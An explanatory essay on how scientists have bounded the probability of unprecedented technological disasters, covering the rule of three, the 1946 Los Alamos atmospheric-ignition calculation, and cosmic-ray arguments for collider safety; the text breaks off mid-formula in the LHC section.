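# How scientists and regulators have judged the odds of technological hazards without precedent

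## Probability and bounds for events that have never occurred

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. For most hazards, the estimate starts with a count of past events. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down in a year, and airlines know how many flights crash. But a few technologies have raised the fear of a disaster that has never happened, which leaves no past events to count. Scientists and regulators have had to decide whether to go ahead with such technologies several times since the 1940s, and three episodes best show how they reasoned.

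During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. The project's own theorists assessed this risk, and Edward Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first bomb test.

In 1999, some people feared that collisions in a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. They feared that the strangelet would convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists assessed this risk, some at Brookhaven's request and others at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's physicists also assessed the risk from black holes before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008.

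The third episode began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA). Some feared an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 the scientists themselves met at Asilomar, California, to decide on what terms the work could continue.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes three main concepts of probability: the support that evidence lends to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in the claim, and a physical feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks.

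The most familiar account of physical probability equates it with frequency. The probability that a patient dies in a certain operation is the number of such deaths divided by the number of operations. This works well for surgery but badly for rare events. On the strict version, a coin that has never been tossed has no probability of heads, and a coin that has been tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended a frequency theory, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

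A disaster without precedent has no frequency of its own, like a coin that nobody has tossed. Any frequency has to be borrowed from a wider group, and the estimate may depend on which group is chosen. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the groups of males, non-smokers and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames, and the survival rate presumably varies from group to group. Similarly, the fact that no earlier particle accelerator destroyed the Earth is evidence about accelerators in general, but it is of little use when the worry concerns something that only the new machine does.

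The remaining option is to treat probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1, given the evidence. A degree of belief can apply to a single event, including one that has never happened. A consistent person's degrees of belief follow the same arithmetic as frequencies and change as evidence comes in, so they aren't arbitrary. Where a long record exists, they settle close to the observed frequency, so motor insurers can ignore the difference. For a first event, there is no record to make people's estimates converge, and two well-informed people can continue to hold very different ones.

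Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that if current theory is correct, the probability of a collider destroying the Earth by producing strangelets is exactly zero. A physicist who nonetheless puts it at one in a billion is expressing how far she trusts the theory, not how often colliders would cause such a disaster.

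### Estimates, upper bounds and acceptable limits

Much of the confusion in these episodes came from mixing up three kinds of number, all of which look alike on the page.

A **probability estimate** is a statement of how likely someone thinks an event is, such as a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain.

An **upper bound** is a value that analysts argue the probability does not exceed. Suppose you hold one ticket in a raffle with a single prize, and you can see 500 sold stubs on the table, with perhaps more in the drawer. Your chance of winning is at most one in 500, but it could be one in 50,000, because you don't know how many stubs are in the drawer.

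An **acceptable limit** is the highest probability at which someone is willing to go ahead. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might hire a tent if the chance of rain is above 10%. No measurement could prove that limit wrong, because it is a choice, and a couple with more to lose from rain might choose 5%.

Official definitions show that judging a risk acceptable involves a choice. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for hazards in American military equipment, defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, sorts risks into intolerable, broadly acceptable, and a middle band where the operator must make a specific case that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable"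 (ALARP). Operators must act on an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. Evidence can show which band a plant falls into, but the edges of the bands are a matter of policy.

Kent proposes testing a bound against a limit by supposing that the true probability equals the bound and asking whether you would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance, but it does not follow that the activity is dangerous. With a limit of one in a million and a bound of one in ten thousand, the true probability could still be zero, and some further argument might show that it is. People also make the opposite mistake when they treat an estimate as an upper bound and forget that the true value can be higher.

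### The rule for zero events

There is one situation in which a record without any disasters does yield a bound, and the derivation takes three lines.

Let p be the unknown probability of the event in one trial. The chance that a single trial passes without the event is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which so clean a record would be a 5% fluke:

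(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If p were larger than that, n trials would pass without an event less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

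After 300 trials without an event, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is often weaker than people expect. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations that such results are compatible with a real risk.

Setting 3/n equal to one in a million gives n = 3,000,000, so a bound that low requires three million trials without the event. The Open University tells its students that one in a million is about 30 seconds in a year. Running three million trials is feasible for a car component but not for a nuclear test. If the event could end the world, nobody could run another trial after it happened.

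At the other end, set n to zero. Then (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is, and no value of p can bring it down to 0.05. **Zero trials give no bound at all**: every probability from 0 to 1 remains open. A single safe trial hardly improves things. Solving 1 − p = 0.05 gives p = 0.95, so after one uneventful test all that the record can establish is that the probability is no higher than 95%. (The 3/n shortcut breaks down for such small n, and one has to go back to the original equation.)

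The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and alike, so three hundred fair-weather flights without an accident do not bound the risk of flying the same aircraft through a thunderstorm.

### How far a bound can lie from an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, worked through a medical example. Radiologists inject a contrast agent so that tissue shows up on a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients, none of whom reacted. For the new agent, the raw frequency is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the risk to the next patient.

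One worked example starts from a prior, a degree of belief held before the data come in. A doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one (0.15%) and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. That opinion carries about as much weight as having already watched 28 patients. Combining it with the 167 uneventful cases through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an estimate of 0.022%. The rule of three, applied to the same 167 patients, gives an upper bound about eighty times larger.

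One objection is that this answer depends partly on the doctor's opinion. Statisticians who want to avoid this often use a "noninformative" prior, meant to express no view, but such priors work poorly when the data contain no events. Winkler and colleagues found that, for a sample of ten with no events, standard noninformative priors gave 95% upper values ranging from almost zero to 24%. The differences shrink as the sample grows, because the prior has less influence on the result. With no trials at all, as when someone is asked for the probability of a disaster without precedent, the answer is just the prior.

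Using the upper bound in place of an estimate is not always cautious either, because it can make a danger look smaller. The daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive as a newborn for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate puts her chance of having the disorder at about 2%, while a proper estimate of the rate puts it at about 5%.

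### Expected loss

The **expected loss** from a possible outcome is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 50 people has an expected loss of 0.05 deaths, the same as a one-in-twenty chance of an accident that kills one.

A small probability can still mean a large expected loss when the possible harm is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 6,000 expected deaths, given the population of six billion that Kent used in 2003. If one in a million is an upper bound on the probability, then 6,000 is an upper bound on the expected deaths, and the true expected loss may be far smaller or zero.

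### Likelihood categories on a risk matrix

Engineers and officials often use a risk matrix instead of exact probabilities. The matrix is a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as "high" or "low". The Department of Defense suggests, but does not require, numerical bands for its likelihood categories. The right-hand column of the table below applies the 3/n rule to those bands.

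| Category | Probability of occurrence | Event-free trials needed to show that the probability is below the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | none |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Improbable | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

There is also a category called "Eliminated", for hazards that engineers have identified and then removed.

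A first-of-kind hazard has no obvious place in this scheme. The bands refer to the number of mishaps over some exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item, and a hazard without precedent has neither mishaps nor exposure. The standard allows an expected number of mishaps in place of an actual one, so an analyst can always enter a judgement, but the category then presents a degree of belief as a frequency. A physicist confident in the theory would rate the killer strangelet "Improbable", a more doubtful colleague could argue for "Remote", and there is no test record to settle the disagreement.

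Another problem is that the bottom band has no lower limit. Probabilities of one in ten million and one in a million billion both count as "Improbable". The difference hardly matters for a faulty valve, but for an event that would kill six billion people, the expected loss is 600 deaths at the first probability and about six millionths of a death at the second.

### Bounds without trials

Nobody could run the dangerous experiment three million times to see what happened, so the people who judged these hazards relied on other methods. The bomb physicists used worst-case calculations, in which they replaced unknown values with ones that overstated the danger and checked whether the reaction would still die out. For colliders, physicists turned to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years. These collisions provide a very large number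 of trials (n), provided that they are like the artificial ones. For black holes at the LHC, physicists combined several arguments so that the case for safety would not depend on any one of them. The biologists at Asilomar mostly did without a probability and relied on containment, physical and biological barriers to keep an organism from spreading. In the years that followed, researchers divided the path from laboratory to epidemic into steps, some of which they could estimate or test separately.

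## Worst-case calculation and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The fear of igniting the atmosphere grew out of an early idea for a hydrogen bomb. In 1941, Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium (heavy hydrogen). In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer called a small group of theorists to Berkeley to judge whether a fission bomb was feasible. Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, repeat the traditional account that the group quickly decided it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb.

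Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski were there. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can combine to form oxygen and carbon, which releases a lot of energy. If the bomb's heat made enough nuclei combine, the energy released might make neighbouring nuclei combine too, and the reaction would spread.

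Alarmed, Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was staying at a lakeside holiday home. In Compton's later account, summarised in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer raised concerns about the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the reaction would not run away.

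Meanwhile Bethe worked on the problem and found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute" and that Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions. Compton never saw Bethe's work and kept worrying. His 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck is the source of the often-repeated odds of "three in a million". Teller said in a filmed recollection for Web of Stories that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of his main arguments for giving the bomb physicists a separate place to work.

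At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

### A report written after the test

The surviving calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Retellings sometimes get the order wrong. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, for example, places the report six months before the test. The report shows how the physicists reasoned once they had time to write the argument out, but it is only indirect evidence of what they had on paper when they fired the bomb.

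### Energy gained against energy lost

A fire spreads if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same condition to air. Nuclear reactions in a hot region produce energy, and the region loses energy mainly through bremsstrahlung, the radiation electrons emit when nuclei deflect them. Air at these temperatures is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer.

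The reaction can keep going only if production exceeds loss at some temperature. The three men called the ratio of loss to production the **safety factor**:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

Above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. They gave temperatures in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a measure of the particles' average energy. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

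A large enough fireball might trap its own radiation, as a star does, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque in its first milliseconds. The 1946 report covers this case briefly. At the temperatures that nitrogen fusion requires, a given volume can hold so much energy as radiation that burning the air would release many orders of magnitude too little energy to fill it.

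### The nitrogen reactions

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats collisions between two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous, because oxygen and the rare gases are much more stable and would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can merge completely and give off a gamma ray, but that happens rarely, and the gamma ray would carry its energy away. More often they rearrange into one heavy and one light fragment. The most energetic of these rearrangements produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. The paper assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, although the one Bethe remembered, which produces oxygen and carbon, releases only about 10 MeV.

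They also considered protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, because intense heat over the sea could raise clouds of steam. They found that protons react with nitrogen over a smaller effective area than nitrogen does with itself. Fragments from one reaction might also strike fresh nitrogen and react again. Experimenters had already measured how readily neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen, and the peak value was about one sixteenth of the value they assumed in the report for two nitrogen nuclei.

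### Two assumptions about the cross-section

Nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei react when they collide. Physicists express this likelihood as a cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, in units called barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The report used two substitutes for the missing measurement.

Under the first assumption, the cross-section is 2 barns at every energy. That is roughly the geometric size of the colliding pair, so this means two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and their electrical repulsion never keeps them apart.

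Under the second, the cross-section is 2 barns only when the nuclei have enough energy to overcome their repulsion, roughly 9 MeV. Below that, it falls in line with the chance of quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The physicist George Gamow worked out this chance in the 1920s, and it drops steeply as the energy falls.

The rate of energy production per nitrogen nucleus then follows from

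½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross-section is σ, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross-section of 2 barns, the formula gives an average of about 420,000 × √T MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus, where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, that is about 1.3 million MeV per second. The two assumptions give the same answer at very high temperatures, where nearly every collision has enough energy to overcome the repulsion between nuclei.

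### The safety factor as the air gets hotter

The loss is harder to calculate because the electrons and nuclei have different temperatures. The fragments from a reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei, which have similar masses, but much more slowly with electrons, which are thousands of times lighter, so the electrons stay cooler. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the electron temperature by setting the rate at which the nuclei heat the electrons equal to the rate at which the electrons radiate energy.

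Under the Gamow assumption, the losses at lower temperatures are thousands of times larger than the gains. As the temperature rises, more collisions have enough energy to cause a reaction, and production gets closer to the losses. The safety factor falls to its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The authors called this fall "the only disquieting feature" of their result.

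A factor of 1.6 means the air would have to produce energy 60% faster than they assumed for the reaction to sustain itself. Since production is proportional to the cross-section, the true cross-section would have to be more than 3.2 barns, not the 2 they assumed. Later measurements suggest that it never exceeds about 1 barn, so the real margin at that temperature was probably at least twice the report's.

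### How much air, and how large a bomb

The argument so far holds for air at any temperature, however it was heated. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" then examines whether a bomb could heat air to 10 MeV.

Heating a small pocket of air would not be enough, because the alpha particles would escape before sharing their energy. An alpha particle from the magnesium reaction carries about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives its range in air as 57 metres. The bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere at least 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.

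The energy needed is easy to work out roughly. A particle in a gas at temperature T has an average kinetic energy of 1.5 × T, so at 10 MeV the nuclei alone need

4 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV

Fissioning one kilogram of uranium or plutonium completely releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms, even without counting the energy that goes to the electrons. The report also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram fissioned at Trinity. A hundred million kilograms of uranium would fill several thousand cubic metres, and the report's abstract refers to bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

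They did the same for less favourable cases. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, because deuterium nuclei have a small charge and less of the energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon, with no alpha particles, the fragments would stop sooner and a 7-metre sphere would be enough. That sphere holds about 1/540 as much air, but the reaction releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher.

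### The further loss through Compton scattering

The paper then considers a bomb large enough to heat the necessary volume. The heated region would lose energy in another way, through an effect named after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer visited in 1942. When a particle of light collides with a very hot electron, on average it takes energy from the electron. This hardly matters in a small hot region, because the light escapes without hitting anything, but in a large one the light hits electrons on its way out and carries off extra energy.

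Compton scattering adds to the safety factor when the hot region is large, and the reaction could have started only in a large hot region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected the scattering to stop a burning front within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. Their abstract concludes that this energy loss "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

Wiescher and Langanke quote the abstract's statement that only much more powerful bombs could reach the critical temperatures, and they read it as leaving open a danger from such bombs. But the abstract's next sentence rules out the reaction even with those bombs, because of Compton scattering.

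### Assumptions in place of data

Because so little was certain, the authors said they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They made a worst-case assumption about each unknown.

| What nobody knew in 1946 | What the authors assumed | Why this overstates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How often colliding nitrogen nuclei react | A cross-section of 2 barns, the full geometric size | Later measurements give about 1 barn at most |
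| How much energy each reaction releases | 17.7 MeV every time | Many reactions have less energetic products |
| How the fragments share their energy | All of it goes to other nuclei first | Some goes straight to electrons, which radiate it away |
| How much of the bomb's heat various minor effects would divert | None | These effects could only reduce the heating |

The method's advantage is that it does not require good estimates of the unknowns. The conclusion would be the same whether the true cross-section was 1 barn or a thousandth of a barn. Relying on a best guess would have been much riskier, as the same group of physicists discovered in those years with another fusion reaction.

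At the 1942 meeting, Konopinski had suggested adding tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, to the deuterium. In 1943, a team at Purdue University measured how readily the two react and found a cross-section so large that Bethe, according to one of the experimenters, "simply did not believe our results" for a time. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 then showed that, at the energies relevant to a bomb, deuterium reacts with tritium a hundred times more readily than with itself. Chadwick and colleagues explain that the cause was a resonance, an energy at which the combined nucleus has an excited state, and that nobody could have predicted it without measurements. An estimate by analogy with ordinary deuterium would have been a hundred times too low, understating the danger.

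Nitrogen could in principle have produced a similar surprise, because at low energies a resonance can push a cross-section well above the geometric size of the nuclei, as it does for deuterium and tritium. For nuclei as heavy and fast as those in air at 10 MeV, the geometric size is close to a true upper limit. A resonance was a more serious worry at the much lower temperatures that a real bomb produces in air. Bethe (1946) addressed it in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by assuming the strongest possible resonance, and the result still fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

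A worst-case calculation has a weakness, since it covers only the reactions and processes on its list. Wiescher and Langanke mention one that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left out. The neutrons that a fission bomb releases turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This did nothing to ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air. A more serious omission affected the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers assumed that lithium-7 was practically inert, but fast neutrons broke it up and produced extra tritium, and the yield far exceeded the prediction.

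### The authors' doubts

The last page of the report is more cautious than the abstract. The authors wrote that Compton quenching must eventually stop a burning front that advances as a simple flat wave, but that a "distant probability" remained that the air could burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe, because of ground shock and radioactive contamination.

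"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But it called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The report does not convert its safety factor of 1.6 into a probability. Kent found the physical argument convincing but saw no way to derive a risk estimate from it. In 2000, he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe considered the analysis definitive and thought it made no sense to speak of probabilities, because no plausible bomb could create the conditions for ignition.

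Teller was willing to use probabilities. He told Web of Stories that later measurements and calculations had lowered the physicists' estimate of the danger from "one in a million" to "none at all, call it one in many trillions". Both men were sure that the atmosphere was safe. No calculation in the 1946 report produces Teller's one in a million, which is best understood as a degree of belief that allows for the analysis having missed something.

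### What the physicists knew in July 1945

There are few documents on the question from before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but they never published it, and historians know of it mainly from references to it. Its argument was probably similar to the later one, though nobody can check this without the text.

Those present gave different accounts of how settled the matter was. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain that the atmosphere would not ignite, and that during the test he was worrying about the initiator, a bomb component he had helped design. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was not amused at first, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). James Conant, the president of Harvard and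 one of the project's senior administrators, later wrote that the flash was so much longer and brighter than he had expected that he immediately thought the atmosphere had caught fire after all.

The mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked on the computing at Los Alamos, recalled in *Mathematics on a Distant Planet* (1998) that a man asked him to check some arithmetic shortly before the test. Hamming planned to give it to a subordinate, but did it himself when he learned that it concerned the probability of the bomb igniting the whole atmosphere. The next day, he told the man that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for the oxygen and nitrogen cross-sections, since no one could have done experiments at the energies needed. The man replied that he had asked him to check the arithmetic, not the physics. When Hamming confided in a friend, the friend told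 him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you".

Hamming published this more than fifty years after the event, so he may have misremembered some details, and he didn't say which calculation he had checked. But his objection was a good one. The 1946 report has the same gap and fills it with the 2-barn assumption. Checking the arithmetic would not show whether 2 barns was really a worst case or whether the list of reactions was complete.

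On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the first test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the proposed hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. Teller, who had first raised the question of ignition, thought the risks had been greater at the test because the conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for a new weapon, so he had a reason to contrast past doubt with present certainty.

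The explosions could not have supplied that certainty, so any reassurance had to come from the physics. By October 1945, there had been three, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Three explosions without igniting the atmosphere give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the probability of ignition per explosion.

### Bridgman and the underwater test

In early 1946 the worry turned to the sea, as the US Navy prepared Operation Crossroads, a series of atomic tests against ships at Bikini Atoll that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist, but he objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that even the best human mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far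 into new territory", and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

In effect, Bridgman was setting the acceptable probability at zero, and even a proof of impossibility would not have satisfied him unless he trusted the people who had made it. He also feared that if the public later learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument, the reaction might end in "the destruction of science itself".

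Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. It is not clear that anyone changed the plans because of it. The letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation that summer, but this is a guess based on the timing.

Bethe's *Bulletin* article appeared two days after Bradbury forwarded the letter. Bethe disagreed that the tests went far into new territory. A bomb's casing, firing mechanism and other inert material absorb so much heat that the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. At that temperature, the nuclei have less energy than those physicists routinely handle in the laboratory. Bethe agreed that extrapolating to higher energies required great caution, because new phenomena were certain to appear there, but extrapolating to lower energies required only standard quantum mechanics,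 which experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed.

Bethe also drew evidence from the stars. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees and contains all the elements abundant in air and water. If any of them reacted quickly at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up or would shine much more brightly. Even one of the more probable reactions, between hydrogen and carbon, would take several million years to consume the sun's carbon. Such slow reactions can sustain a star because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas the small volume heated by a bomb loses its energy almost at once. Bethe treated this evidence as supplementary because physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was partly theoretical.

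Bethe's article and the 1946 report thus protect against different mistakes. His argument depends on the air staying relatively cool, and he said that any improved bomb would need a detailed new study before a test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for air at any temperature, but had to rely on a cross-section that nobody had measured at the energies they needed. The Navy exploded its underwater bomb on 25 July 1946, three weeks before the date on their report.

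### Measurements, and the conditions for an ocean detonation

Some of the missing data came in the 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator for the purpose early in the decade, and a team that included Alexander Zucker measured the fusion of nitrogen with nitrogen and of oxygen with oxygen. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the figures mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the geometric size of the nuclei would suggest. This result replaced the report's most important assumption with a measured value that implied less danger.

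In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the question in the *Bulletin* and drew a sharp rebuttal from Bethe. Dudley wanted someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a new analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres*, in *Physical Review A*. Both worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found.

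Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions needed for a detonation to spread indefinitely through a layer of gas or liquid. They considered two kinds of detonation. In the first, which the 1946 report treats at length, matter is much hotter than the radiation passing through it. In the second, which the report dismisses in a few lines, matter and radiation have similar temperatures, as in a star. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation under any circumstances.

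They also calculated that a detonation could spread through the oceans if one hydrogen atom in 300 were deuterium, twenty times the actual proportion of about one in 6,000. Even then, starting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which released 50 megatons.

The safety margin for the oceans is easier to judge than the safety factor of 1.6 for the atmosphere. A reader of the 1946 report has to decide whether its estimates for nuclear reactions that nobody had observed could have been wrong by 60%. For the oceans, the corresponding mistake would be to miscount the deuterium in seawater by a factor of twenty, and a chemist can measure the deuterium in a glass of water.

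## Cosmic rays as evidence that colliders are safe

Bethe had used the stars as a natural test of how hot nuclei behave, and the physicists who assessed colliders had a closer comparison in cosmic rays. These are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that travel through space at nearly the speed of light. When one strikes a nucleus in the air or in a lunar rock, the collision is much like one between two beams in an accelerator. The most energetic rays cause collisions far more violent than any machine can produce.

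The cosmic-ray argument uses the rule of three to put an upper bound on the chance that a collider causes a disaster. Physicists count the natural collisions that were at least as energetic as the planned ones and treat each as a trial that passed without disaster. They then multiply the resulting bound per collision by the number of planned collisions to get a bound for the whole experiment.

The risk from a collision depends on how tightly its energy is packed, not on the total amount. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy mattered, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than running any accelerator. Two protons colliding in the LHC have about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, but it is concentrated in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus.

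### Vacuum decay

Piet Hut and Martin Rees used the cosmic-ray argument in *Nature* in 1983 to examine the largest disaster anyone has suggested a collider might cause. In modern physics, empty space may be able to exist in several states, which physicists call vacuums. If ours is not the one with the lowest energy, it is like a ball lying in a hollow partway down a hillside, which stays put until something knocks it out. A violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into the lower state, creating a bubble that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

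Such a bubble would expand too fast for anyone to see it coming, but its speed also makes evidence easier to collect. If a collision had started a bubble anywhere close enough for light to have reached us since, the bubble would have reached us too. Physicists call this region of space and time our past light cone. Hut and Rees could therefore count collisions throughout it, not only those on Earth. The most violent ones happen when two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Hut and Rees found that about 100,000 collisions at energies of 10⁸ TeV or more had occurred in our past light cone without starting a bubble. (One TeV is a trillion electronvolts, or a million MeV.) The LHC's design energy is 14 TeV, about seven million times lower. Hut later wrote in *Vacuum Stability* that accelerators might pass 1,000 TeV during this century, which would still be far below the energies cosmic rays have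 reached.

At lower energies, collisions are much more common. Busza and colleagues updated the figures for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the Brookhaven machine that alarmed people in 1999. It was built to collide gold nuclei at 100 GeV (billion electronvolts) for each proton or neutron in each beam. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place in our past light cone at that energy or above. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the bound on RHIC triggering vacuum decay is roughly

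2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The rule of three would triple this bound, which hardly matters when it is so small. Very heavy nuclei like gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold–gold collision needs two of them, so there have been about 10¹⁰ times fewer gold–gold collisions than iron–iron ones. That raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Even if the estimate of how much gold cosmic rays contain were wrong by several powers of ten, the bound would still be tiny.

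### The count for the Large Hadron Collider

Shortly before the LHC started up, CERN's management asked five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, to review the machine's safety. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) sets out a count that readers can check.

The two kinds of collision first have to be put on the same scale. In the LHC, two protons of 7 TeV meet head-on, and all 14 TeV is available to make new particles. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton spends most of its energy carrying the debris forward. The useful energy is

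√(2 × E × m)

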